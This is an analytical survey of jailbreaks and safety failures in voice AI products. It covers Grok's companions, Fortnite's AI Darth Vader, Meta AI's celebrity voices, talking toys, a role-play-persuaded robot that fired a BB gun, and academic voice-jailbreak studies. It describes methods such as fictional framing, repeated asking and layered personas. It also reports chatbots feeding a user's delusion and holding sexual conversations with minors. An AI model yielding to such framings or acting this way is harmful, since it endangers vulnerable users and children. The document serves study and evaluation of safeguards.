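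The children were talking about soccer and hadn't tried to jailbreak anything, so this looks like either unprompted misbehavior or a permitted persona that gave no warning of what it permitted. Nasser's complaint was partly about the label. She told CBC, in a remark Accardi quotes in *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*, that a word like "R-rated" or "spicy" would have kept her son from pressing the button. Kids Mode was also off, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have helped, and at 12 the boy was under Grok's minimum age. But a parent who has left NSFW off can reasonably expect a soccer debate to stay clean.

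xAI answered CBC's questions with an apparently automated message, "Legacy media lies", and Tesla didn't respond, as MobileSyrup (2025) reported.

### A delusion that Ani fed

A BBC investigation from 2026, republished by Hiru News, describes a more serious case from the previous August. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, downloaded Grok out of curiosity and became hooked after his cat died. He talked to Ani for up to five hours a day, according to PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient*. Within days Ani told him it could feel and that xAI was watching the two of them. It named real xAI employees who had supposedly discussed him in a meeting. He searched for the names, found the people, and took this as proof.

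One night in mid-August, Ani's voice told him that people were on their way to kill him and would make it look like suicide. He picked up a hammer and went outside at three in the morning, but the street was empty.

Hourican recorded many of these conversations and gave them to the BBC, so reporters could examine more than the one striking moment a typical viral clip shows. His case is much better documented as a result. The published account doesn't describe him using any trick to get past a safeguard. xAI had instructed Ani to be codependent, but there is no sign that the company wanted the character to invent assassins.

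Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist at City University New York, tested five AI models with simulated conversations and found Grok the most likely to lead a user into delusion. He told the BBC that Grok jumps into role-play "with zero context". That fits a company that builds characters and puts few limits on them, but this approach can't fully explain why users develop delusions. The BBC spoke to 14 people who had experienced delusions after using a wide range of AI models, including ChatGPT.

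xAI didn't respond to the BBC, and it hadn't responded when the New York Times asked what safeguards its companions had. A fuller reply came in November 2026, under the company's new name, SpaceXSI, but it concerned images. Virginia and Oregon had sued over sexualized pictures made with Grok, and Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes the Virginia complaint, which called weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature." SpaceXSI answered that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That defense treats the user as an attacker. It would be an awkward fit for Nasser's children or for Hourican.

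### The argument over permissive design

The case for Grok's approach is that adults should be able to have the conversations they want. Demand clearly exists. In *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, Bell (2026) cited a report that put NSFW uses at "well over half" of all Grok traffic, not only voice. Alex Cardinell, founder of the companion company Nomi AI, told Conger that many of his users are divorced or widowed and that a chatbot can be a safer outlet than meeting people in person. He said a user can withdraw consent "by just closing the app."

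Permissive design also seems likely to remove a motive for jailbreaking, but only for the things a developer decides to allow. People used games, persistence or skill to make the AVM recordings, whereas Goodside got a more alarming noise from Grok by asking for it. Someone who can choose Sexy from a menu has no reason to look for a prompt that defeats a ban on erotic speech. Permissive design does nothing about requests for dangerous instructions, however, and it doesn't stop people from looking for loopholes in sexual content. The Daily Beast reported in July 2025 that users regularly swapped tips for getting around restrictions on explicit material.

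One Grok user's experience weakens the claim that adults get what they ask for. Carlos, who gave Conger only his first name, told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy. He could close the app, as Cardinell says, but he couldn't get the companion he was asking for. According to social media posts cited by International Business Times UK, Ani's programming calls for a character who is "extremely jealous", so the persona may have been working as intended.

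Critics worry most about children. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, Meta and ten other companies, urging them to do more to protect children from AI-generated erotic content. That is harder when a voice assistant allows erotic talk for adults than when it refuses everyone, because the developer must rely on an age check that a child may get past by lying. LBC's test suggests that Ani's check was inadequate. A developer could answer much of this criticism with a strong age check and a model that changed course when a user mentioned being 12.

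Age limits are harder to enforce in cars. BroBible reported that Tesla owners needed no Grok account, so there may be no stated age to check. An account would identify only the owner, but anyone in the car can talk to Grok and everyone hears the answer. *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reports that Teslas accounted for millions of Grok voice conversations a day by October 2026.

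## User recordings from Gemini Live, game characters and voice demos

Google opened Gemini Live to paying subscribers six weeks before OpenAI finished the wide release of AVM, but there is much less public evidence of users jailbreaking it. A web search found no documented case of a user talking Gemini Live into breaking Google's rules. Recordings may well exist on TikTok or in private chat groups, where a search could easily miss them.

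A widely reported voice jailbreak involved Google's Gemini, which generated the lines for a talking Darth Vader in the video game *Fortnite* in May 2025. Players had him swearing within an hour and a half.

### Why Gemini Live clips are scarce

Strong safeguards are one possible explanation, but the Vader case and a jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro make it hard to believe that Gemini Live has escaped notice just because nobody can jailbreak a Google model. Android Authority reported that Aim Intelligence, a South Korean startup that tests AI systems, needed only five minutes to jailbreak Gemini 3 Pro and get detailed instructions for creating the smallpox virus. The report doesn't say that the testers used Gemini Live, which may have checks of its own. The Vader case is also limited evidence about Gemini Live, because Fortnite's developer chose the instructions and filters.

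OffSeq's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that the planted-message attack on Gemini's voice assistant could control smart home devices or start a Zoom call. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether a user could persuade Gemini Live to break its own rules.

Gemini Live may be a less interesting target than ChatGPT's voice mode because OpenAI had shown its model singing and then forbidden it to sing, which gave users something specific to try to get back. Tone seems a weaker explanation for why only ChatGPT produced famous clips. TechRadar's *I tried the most realistic AI voice companion ever created* contrasts the voices of both ChatGPT and Gemini with a rival that imitates human imperfections. If the two sound about equally polished, tone can't explain the difference.

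It's also possible that reporters paid less attention. They were watching AVM closely after the comparisons with *Her*, and a rude remark from an ordinary assistant isn't much of a story without a famous voice or a big launch. But the press did cover Google's failures with Gemini 3 and Vader.

A lack of material to post is an unlikely reason. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* explains that users can review a transcript after a conversation. Android Central's *Google rolls out new Gemini Live experience with saved audio recordings* described an updated version that also stored audio files in the user's activity log. A user who jailbroke Gemini Live could therefore document it quite well. However, users can switch between typing and talking in the same chat, so, as with AVM, a clip might not show that the jailbreak was typed.

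A less tempting target and less press interest seem more likely than unusually strong safeguards, but the evidence for any of these is weak.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, added the talking Vader on May 16, 2025. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad, then press a button to speak to him. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) describes the feature as experimental and says that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the replies, which ElevenLabs' speech model Flash v2.5 turned into audio. The voice was a replica of James Earl Jones's, the original voice of Vader, who died in 2024. Jones had signed over the rights to his voice, and his family approved of the project.

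At least the second half of this system was a cascaded pipeline that produced each reply as text before converting it to speech, so Epic could check it before anyone heard it. Epic told Game File that it had built "system instructions and filters" against replies that broke its Community Rules or might harm players (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Someone who examined the game's code found bans on sexual and romantic language, politics, negative body image and other topics. Kotaku reported that the list also covered gambling and V-Bucks, the game's currency.

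Players got around these rules with simple methods. The streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what food he ate. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025) reports that he replied, "'Freaking, fucking'—such vulgarity does not become you." Vader repeated the forbidden word only to scold her for it. A language model can treat quoting a word as different from using it, but a developer that doesn't want the word spoken in an all-ages game needs to block both. A plain word filter on the text should have caught this reply, so Epic's filters either didn't cover the word or failed to stop it.

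An X user called GasSpares got Vader to say a homophobic slur. PC Gamer inferred from the reply, which mentioned "the lexicon of carcinogens", that someone had asked him about British slang for cigarettes. One such word is also a slur, so the question would have prompted the model to say it without asking for anything hateful.

PC Gamer also saw signs that Vader could be tricked into saying names that look ordinary in writing but sound obscene when spoken. This old prank works particularly well on a voice product because a text filter doesn't flag the name the language model writes, and the speech model then says it aloud. A developer would have to check how a reply sounds as well as how it is spelled.

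Some of Vader's strange lines were not the result of jailbreaks. Kotaku collected remarks in which he suggested a player was adopted, congratulated a virtual pop star and dismissed Spanish as a language for smugglers. Insults and contempt suit an evil overlord, but his answer to a question about Pride Month is harder to judge. He called it "a fleeting celebration of identity" and told the player to keep clinging to "your delusions". The answer contains no slur for a filter to find, but many people would hear it as the game expressing contempt for gay people.

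### How fast Epic reacted

According to PC Gamer, Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. The swearing clip was circulating by 8:30, and the slur clip followed about 40 minutes later. At 11:19, Epic said it had "pushed a hotfix immediately" (a small change to the running game) and that the problem shouldn't happen again.

Epic gave a more exact figure in a statement to a Kotaku reporter, reproduced in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, saying it had deployed the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing happening in the game. This is compatible with the 11:19 announcement, because Epic may have fixed the problem well before posting about it. If the figure is right, the fix was in place by 9:00 at the latest, shortly before the slur clip appeared. Either GasSpares recorded the clip before the fix, or he got Vader to say a slur after Epic had patched the character for swearing.

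Kotaku similarly reported that players found other ways to get slurs after Epic had removed the expletives. Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* reported that Epic quickly fixed each slip but that the work was "proving tricky". Epic worked impressively fast for a live game, but it was fixing individual replies while players looked for new ones.

Epic responded to the slur clip separately. In a public reply quoted in PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), it said that Vader had been responding to a prompt "around 'carcinogens'" and that another hotfix should stop him from doing so. This makes the recording more believable, since Epic probably wouldn't explain and patch a fabricated reply. Epic didn't say whether it had changed the instructions, the filters or both.

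Epic told Game File that Vader would eventually leave the squad of anyone who repeatedly tried to make him break his rules, and that the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. Limiting retries lowers a player's chance of success. Epic didn't say how many attempts Vader allows. If he left after five and a trick worked 5 percent of the time, a player would have about a 23 percent chance of success, compared with 64 percent over twenty attempts. But one clip is enough to embarrass Epic, and if 1,000 players each used all five attempts, about 226 of them would succeed.

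Epic also required players under 13 to get a parent's permission to talk to Vader, Kotaku reported on the first day, and let anyone report an offensive reply. The permission setting is more useful than Grok's check, which only asks for a year of birth, because access was off by default for children. But it does little for children who see clips on social media, or whose parents agreed because they assumed Vader wouldn't swear.

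The performers' union SAG-AFTRA also filed a legal complaint over Vader, but it objected to the use of AI for the role, not to what the character said.

### Sesame's Maya and Miles

In early 2025 the startup Sesame released a demo with two voices, Maya and Miles. According to TechSpot, the company's founders include Brendan Iribe, former chief executive of the virtual reality company Oculus. The voices were lifelike enough to unsettle people. Edwards (2025) reported in Ars Technica that PCWorld editor Mark Hachman was still "freaked out" fifteen minutes after his call because the voice reminded him of someone he had dated in high school.

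Users got the demo to act out dramatic scenes. Gavin Purcell, a podcast host, posted a video on Reddit in which the human plays an embezzler arguing with a boss. Edwards found it hard to tell which speaker was the AI. BGR's *This New AI Voice Demo Will Blow Your Mind* cited another user who reported even quicker and wittier responses. Its reviewer found that the demo moved easily from ordinary conversation into role-play.

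None of this is evidence of a jailbreak. A conversational demo might be expected to play an angry boss, and neither account describes Sesame forbidding it. Web searches found no well-documented case of a user defeating the demo's safeguards, and no company reply to one. The posts were about how human the voices sounded, so users had little need to break a rule to get a striking recording.

The rules are also difficult to establish. When Sesame released its base speech model for anyone to download in March 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported that its safety approach consisted of guidelines asking people not to misuse it, for instance by cloning voices without permission. Guidelines don't prevent misuse, so ignoring them doesn't defeat a safeguard. Sesame's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lists prohibited uses and mentions a moderation team, but it is dated July 2026, more than a year after the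 first wave of recordings, so it can't show what the original demo was supposed to refuse.

### A robot that refused, then fired

The refusal is much clearer in a 2025 video by the YouTube channel InsideAI. Its presenter gave a BB gun to Max, a humanoid robot running on ChatGPT, and asked it to shoot him. Max declined several times. Lam (2025) reports in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* that the presenter then threatened to shut down AI systems, including Max, and recast the request as role-play. NDTV reported that once he asked Max to play a robot that would like to shoot him, it fired and hit him in the chest.

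If the video shows what it appears to show, this is a jailbreak, because the same request failed when the presenter made it plainly and succeeded when he made it part of a story. The threat came between the two attempts and may have contributed, but he would have needed to try the role-play without it to find out. Role-play is a familiar jailbreak method, but here it led to a physical act. A robot playing a villain may fire the shot that a chatbot would only describe, and it could hurt someone even if that person had called it a game.

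The evidence is weaker than the coverage suggests. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* called the scene a "stunt" and placed it about ten minutes into a video on the dangers of AI. The channel had an interest in getting the robot to fire, and an edited video can leave out failed attempts or help from a person off camera.

Other armed machines obeyed voice commands with no sign that a safeguard had been bypassed. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes a YouTuber who got a robot dog with a flamethrower to shoot flames at him, and it mentions no refusal. Another builder, known as sts_3d, connected a gun to OpenAI's service for voice developers and had it fire on command. The model needed no persuading and offered further help after a volley. According to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry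 gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, OpenAI said it had told him to stop because its policies forbid using its services to develop or use weapons.

### One character or many

Vader was an easy target partly because getting him to swear even once was enough to make the news, whereas swearing was normal for Grok's Unhinged personality. People also knew how Vader was supposed to sound, so viewers could get the joke immediately.

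A narrow character is also easier to fix. Vader doesn't need to explain British slang, so Epic could block a word everywhere in his speech without spoiling the game. Blocking words is harder in a general assistant like Gemini Live, because someone might ask what a slur means after hearing it at school, or want help translating a novel that contains it. Google would have to judge the purpose of each request, which users can lie about. It would also have to do this for medicine, chemistry, sex, politics and everything else people ask about, so fixing one bad reply protects a much smaller part of the product.

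Epic has since given up some of the advantage of having a single character. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced a tool that lets people who build games inside Fortnite write AI characters and choose their voices. A newer Gemini model takes in the player's speech and writes the reply, and ElevenLabs' technology again supplies the voice. Epic added safety layers to the model and banned romantic companions. It also banned creators from designing characters to get around its restrictions, with penalties up to an account ban.

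Epic wrote Vader's instructions, and players tried to get around them. Now that creators write characters too, a creator may be the one trying to defeat the safeguards, and a player could hear forbidden speech without trying to elicit it. Epic can still update the shared safety layers for everyone, but correcting one creator's instructions won't fix another's.

Creators have been able to publish these characters since July 30, 2026. Epic Games also gave 36 of its own characters set voices and personas, according to its *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). Creators can't edit some of them, including Peely and Midas, according to Epic's *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30*, so Epic controls how its best-known characters talk, much as it did with Darth Vader. A news search found no reports of players jailbreaking the new characters, but a failure in one small creator's game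 would attract far less notice than Darth Vader using a slur.

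## Tests by reporters, watchdogs and testing companies

People post voice clips because they are funny or shocking, so some serious failures seldom get posted. An adult who got a chatbot to talk about sex while posing as a child would have little reason to share the recording. Reporters and watchdog groups have tested for that failure by posing as children and documenting the replies.

### Celebrity voices on Meta AI

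Meta AI is the assistant in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. In 2025 it could speak in voices that Meta had licensed from celebrities, including the wrestler John Cena and the actresses Kristen Bell and Judi Dench. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta had assured the celebrities that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

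The newspaper began testing in January 2025, after learning that Meta employees were worried about the chatbots, and held hundreds of conversations over several months. The testers registered some accounts to 13-year-olds. In other conversations they stated a user's age aloud or in writing, or posed as adults talking to a bot that played a minor. The article doesn't break the conversations down by age, product or outcome.

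Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with the 13-year-olds' accounts, even when the tester first gave an age and school grade. Using Cena's voice, it also entered a graphic sexual scenario with a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl. When a tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on a similar scene, Meta AI, in the same voice, described Cena's arrest for statutory rape.

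Meta AI often refused at first or steered the supposed teenager toward something harmless, such as building a snowman. The testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. This took about as much skill as making ChatGPT scream, which the TikTok user did by asking again.

Not all of this was jailbreaking. Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, so a bot that talked about sex with an adult was usually doing what the company allowed. With minors, though, such talk broke the rules. The Journal quotes an internal note in which a Meta employee warned that the AI "will violate its rules" within a few prompts, even with a user who has said they are 13. Testers who persuaded Meta AI to continue after it refused had defeated a safeguard, but if it never refused, the safeguard for children was either missing or too weak to notice.

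It is unclear how much of the testing was spoken. In a letter to Meta, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and counterparts in 27 other states called the Cena exchange a "text conversation" in which the assistant answered in Cena's voice. But according to heise online's *Meta AI*, the Journal found that sexualized conversations were possible in voice mode as well as in text. If the tester typed and only the replies were audible, the exchange shows that Meta failed to block explicit speech in a licensed voice, but it doesn't show that talking to the bot made it easier to persuade.

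Meta called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025) pointed out that the company didn't deny that its products had behaved this way. Meta also cut off sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. The Journal then retested Meta AI and found that it still often engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were underage. In August 2025, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid all romantic or sexual conversation with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

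### Grok's companion for teenagers

The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. Its testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17, some with true ages and some with false ones, and tried the voice modes and companions with Kids Mode on and off. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers couldn't use.

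A user who gave the app a teenager's real age got two voice modes for children, a story time and a trivia game, and one companion, Good Rudi, the well-behaved version of the red panda. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to use the adult companions' voices and produce explicit sexual content. It also engaged in erotic role-play with Kids Mode on. This is much stronger evidence than the July 2025 complaints about Ani, because the explicit material reached accounts that xAI had reason to treat as minors'.

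It is hard to say whether this was a jailbreak, because it is unclear from the assessment how far the testers steered the conversation toward sex. Persuasion can change what a model says, but the switch to a different character's voice looks more like the app mixed up its companions' settings. If so, xAI had to fix a software fault as well as train the model.

Grok occasionally asked whether a user was 18, and the testers could just say yes. It didn't become more careful when they mentioned classes, parents or being underage.

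In describing its methods, Common Sense Media doesn't say how many conversations it had or define "prolonged", so a parent can't tell whether Good Rudi's safeguards fail after 20 minutes or after several evenings. xAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the findings about the companion.

### Hamming's calls to Ani

Hamming sells tools for testing and monitoring voice agents. In September 2025 it published *We Jailbroke Grok's AI Companion* (Sharma, 2025), an account of 14 test calls to Ani. The testers gave the character layers of personal details, quirks and rules of behavior, and recast it as a human with opinions. Ani then made what Sharma calls "disturbing statements about humanity."

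Hamming's marketing page, *We jailbroke Grok's AI companion*, describes this as a full bypass of Ani's guardrails, then promotes the company's automated red teaming. Hamming had an interest in a dramatic result, though it did post a recording of a conversation. Neither account identifies the xAI rule that Ani supposedly broke. xAI had instructed Ani to be jealous and sexually forward, so a gloomy opinion of humanity might have been within the character's limits.

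The calls also don't provide an attack success rate, because Hamming doesn't say how many of the 14 worked. Even a count would have given only a rough estimate. If one of the 14 calls had succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2 percent to 34 percent. That interval assumes independent calls with the same prompt, but testers usually change an attack as they develop it. The only average Hamming reports is Ani's delay before speaking, which was 4.5 seconds, three times the firm's threshold.

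### Toys that gave way in long conversations

The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four talking AI toys in 2025. One couldn't hold an internet connection well enough to be tested fully. The others were Miko 3, a small robot; Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's Grok model; and FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that all three tended to dodge early questions about sex, drugs and violence or to suggest asking an adult.

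The researchers then kept talking to the toys for between ten minutes and an hour and returned to mature subjects. The rocket mostly kept to its limits, but after a researcher brought up a single sexual topic, the Kumma bear went into increasingly graphic detail and introduced further topics.

Miko 3 held up because it retained very little of the conversation. When a researcher told it his favorite color and immediately asked for it back, the robot couldn't name it. It handled each question as if it were the first, so a gradual approach had little to build on. This fits the explanation that earlier turns helped get ChatGPT to sing "Eleanor Rigby", but the toys also differed in their models and instructions, so the comparison isn't clean. Murray and colleagues caution that a toy could answer the same question differently another time and that their findings are only a sample.

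After the tests, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products while it worked on the software, and OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy's access to its models, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*.

PIRG tested seven toys a year later. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers as their filters became less reliable during a conversation. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as 3. It had also failed in 2025, when the company said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review." Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026).

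Kumma's improvement in the repeat test suggests that a toy company can make safeguards hold up better in long conversations. But FoloToy may mainly have fixed the toy's responses on subjects PIRG had publicized, much as Epic patched Darth Vader's replies one at a time.

### False news read aloud

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, compared how ChatGPT's voice mode, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ responded to 20 false claims (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, *Risky AI*, 2026). Testers presented each claim to every product in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for a script that presented it as fact. Some of the script requests included instructions meant to get around safeguards.

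Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 of its 60 replies, ChatGPT in 13 and Alexa+ in none. Script requests were by far the most effective, with failure rates of 45 and 50 percent for Gemini Live and ChatGPT. NewsGuard's text is inconsistent about which product had the higher rate, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* assigns it to ChatGPT. Each product received 20 script requests, so the difference is one reply. Neutral questions produced a false claim from Gemini Live and ChatGPT about 5 percent of the time each.

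This test provides some evidence on Gemini Live that user recordings don't, but it doesn't clearly show jailbreaking. Blachez and colleagues don't link the failures to a particular Google or OpenAI rule, and most of the requests contained no trick. Results also varied by subject. ChatGPT repeated none of the false health claims, and when a tester asked for a radio segment calling the hepatitis B vaccine unsafe, it debunked the idea.

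OpenAI declined to comment and Google didn't answer. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, credited partnerships with news organizations and guardrails throughout Alexa+. The perfect score shows that a voice product can refuse all 60 of these prompts, but not which of Amazon's measures was responsible or whether Alexa+ also refuses many harmless requests.

### What planning adds to a recording

NewsGuard's results include the 46 prompts that did not get Gemini Live to repeat a falsehood, which posted clips would leave out. Stating the method also lets others repeat the test. The Journal specified the age on the accounts and the kind of request that overcame a refusal, so Meta could look for the same failure in its own product. Because reporters asked Meta for a response, the public learned that the company disputed the conversations' relevance but not their existence.

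None of these testers drew a random sample of real conversations, however, and most published only selected quotations or clips. Full transcripts would have been more useful because they let readers check what the tester said just before a bad reply and how many harmless replies came first. One watchdog, ParentsTogether Action, did release full conversations for *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Its researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI, where users create chatbots. These conversations appear to have been typed, so they aren't evidence about voice.

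Transcripts don't correct for how testers choose which bots to test. ParentsTogether Action logged 669 harmful replies in 50 hours, or about one every five minutes. The researchers first spent 15 minutes with each of 50 popular bots, dropped the 24 that showed too little initiative, and had their longer conversations with the other 26. Bots that volunteer ideas probably have more chances to suggest something harmful, so the rate may be higher than a child would encounter across all 50.

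Comparison groups are even rarer. A tester could check whether Meta's age settings had any effect by following the same script on a teenager's account and an adult's. The tester could also check whether voice matters by speaking the script on one account and typing it on another. PIRG compared toys and NewsGuard compared products, but none of these tests isolated the effect of speech.

### Was the testing too contrived?

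Meta's objection is correct about prevalence, because hundreds of conversations designed to find a failure can't show how many teenagers had sexual conversations with Meta AI. Meta was better placed to estimate that number from its own records, but its statement to the Journal included no figure.

The objection is weaker as a defense of the safeguard. A rule against sexual role-play with minors has to work when a minor asks for it, and some will. The attorneys general cited reporting that nearly a billion people used Meta AI each month. If one in 100,000 of them had such a conversation, that would be about 10,000 people a month.

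The significance of these tests depends largely on how hard the testers had to push. A curious 14-year-old could easily think of asking a bot to return to the previous scene, although Meta's spokesman described people who "spend hours manipulating our products". Romantic conversations were also common. People familiar with Meta's work told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main way people used its AI personas. The testers' most unusual step was saying they were children, and the safeguard depended on that information.

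Common Sense Media's findings are harder to dismiss on this ground because its testers deliberately stayed within what most teenagers could do. The objection applies more strongly to Hamming's calls, since few people would build a layered backstory for Ani by accident. Someone who did so to hear what it would say about humanity would mostly be getting the kind of answer they wanted.

The objection is partly valid for toys. A four-year-old is unlikely to raise the subjects that PIRG's researchers raised, or to keep returning to them for an hour. Murray and colleagues also doubted that young children could do what an adult did in a New York Times case, which was to use more aggressive prompting to make another Curio toy say where to find guns and bleach. But after just one sexual topic came up, Kumma started adding others, and a child could raise one by repeating a word from an older sibling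 without knowing what it means.

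## Controlled experiments on voice jailbreaks

Academic researchers have compared how AI models respond to the same requests in speech and in writing, which the tests of Meta AI, Grok and talking toys did not do. They have mostly used the APIs that AI companies sell to developers rather than the consumer apps.

### The VoiceJailbreak study

Xinyue Shen and three colleagues at CISPA, a German research center for information security, ran an early experiment using the ChatGPT app and published it in May 2024 as *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*. They randomly picked 30 questions, five for each of six kinds of content that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy.

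OpenAI offered voice only in the app at the time, so the team ran the tests by hand. They converted each question to speech with a text-to-speech model and played it from a laptop about 10 centimeters from a phone in a quiet room. Two authors judged whether each reply answered the question and discussed the doubtful ones. The project took about 1,000 conversations over ten days. The paper doesn't report how many times each test was repeated, but its rates are consistent with a single try for each pairing of a question with a prompt.

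The model answered 7 of the 30 questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, a rate of 0.233. The researchers then added the questions to five text jailbreak prompts that had worked well on earlier OpenAI models, and had the computer voice read everything aloud. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.033, lower than the rate without a jailbreak.

The researchers offer two explanations. OpenAI seems to have had a safeguard that recognized known jailbreak prompts. Most of the prompts drew the same short refusal even when followed by "What is 1 + 1?", so the app must have been reacting to the jailbreak rather than the question. The prompts were also badly suited to speech. They averaged 422 words and took almost three minutes to read aloud, and a natural pause between sentences could make the app respond before the forbidden question came.

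The team's own method, VoiceJailbreak, was much shorter, at about 25 words and eight seconds. The first turn gave the model a fictional setting and character, and the second presented the forbidden request as the plot. The average attack success rate across three versions of the story was 0.778. The method succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts with fraud questions and 7 of 15 with pornography questions.

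Most of the attack's success came from its fictional framing. One version of the story had an attack success rate of 0.733 when complete, 0.467 without the character, and 0.300 with only the reworded request. Putting the complete version into one turn lowered the rate to 0.600.

The rise in success rate from 0.033 to 0.778 makes the method look stronger than it was, because the lower figure comes from an attack that did worse than asking plainly. Compared with asking plainly, the story roughly tripled the success rate. The judges also counted an answer as a success whether or not it would help a criminal. In the paper's bank robbery example, ChatGPT recommended disguises, a lookout and a getaway driver, all of which are common knowledge. When the researchers used the same story to ask about making a chemical weapon, ChatGPT refused.

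### How much 30 questions can show

VoiceJailbreak's ASR of 0.778 corresponds to 70 successes in 90 attempts, since the team tried three stories on 30 questions. Another random draw of questions would have given a somewhat different rate, and a confidence interval estimates how different. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

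Here p is the attack success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.778 and n = 90, the formula gives 0.766 ± 0.085, or about 68 to 85 percent.

Even that range is probably too narrow. The formula is meant for independent attempts, but each question appears three times, and a question that is easy to get answered with one story is probably easy with the others. For a single story that succeeded on 24 of the 30 questions, the interval is 63 to 90 percent. For one story in one category, 4 successes out of 5 was a common result, and the interval for that result is 38 to 96 percent.

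The paper's smaller findings are therefore weakly supported. The researchers report that the storytelling technique of foreshadowing raised the ASR for pornography from 0.400 to 0.600, a difference of one question out of five. The main contrast, between the stories and spoken versions of typed jailbreaks, is much better supported. The spoken versions succeeded 5 times in 150, with an interval of roughly 1 to 8 percent, far below the range for the stories.

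### Which voice system the study tested

Shen and colleagues almost certainly tested ChatGPT's older cascaded voice pipeline, a chain of separate models, although they describe their target as GPT-4o's new end-to-end voice mode, which could hear tone and emotion. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's audio abilities on May 13, 2024, but had not released them. Two days later, Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that the app still used the older pipeline and that its "4o" label was confusing a lot of people.

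The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* pointed out the likely mix-up when it covered the paper. On the day AVM launched, two months later, MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024) still described the existing voice feature as one that converted speech to text and back. The paper's results also fit this description, since three different synthetic voices produced identical success rates in every category, as one would expect if the language model received only a transcript.

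The study is therefore good evidence that a story could get past the safeguards of ChatGPT's voice feature in May 2024. It is poor evidence about AVM because the model tested probably received text rather than audio, so the results can't show whether a speech-to-speech model is easier to jailbreak. The problem with pauses may also affect AVM, since it too treated a silence as the end of a request.

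Later tests suggest that OpenAI's newer models resisted the stories. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in audio, reused the VoiceJailbreak attacks. A developer version of GPT-4o that handled audio directly refused 99.4 percent of them, and a cascade, in which OpenAI's transcription model passed text to GPT-4o, refused 98.9 percent. The switch to handling audio directly therefore can't explain the improvement, and *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have patched this weakness specifically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53 percent of the attacks, and its Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 31 percent.

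### The 2025 study of Gemini

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *'Do as I say not as I do'*, attacked Gemini in February 2025 with typed and spoken input. They used Google's developer interface, not the Gemini Live app. They typed a message that set up a fictional scene, then sent a recording that contained the forbidden question among several harmless ones. Across 2,100 prompts in seven forbidden categories, they report an average attack success rate of 0.81, ranging from 0.67 for misinformation to 0.93 for illegal activity.

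The attack success rate fell to 0.57 when the researchers removed the harmless questions, and to 0.28 when they also removed the typed message. The paper reports an average of 0.12 for the request alone, but the seven category rates printed beside it average about 0.06.

The typed message alone doubled the success rate, so this attack is only partly a voice jailbreak. The published comparison has no all-typed version, so the recording may have helped, made no difference, or made the attack weaker than it would have been in writing.

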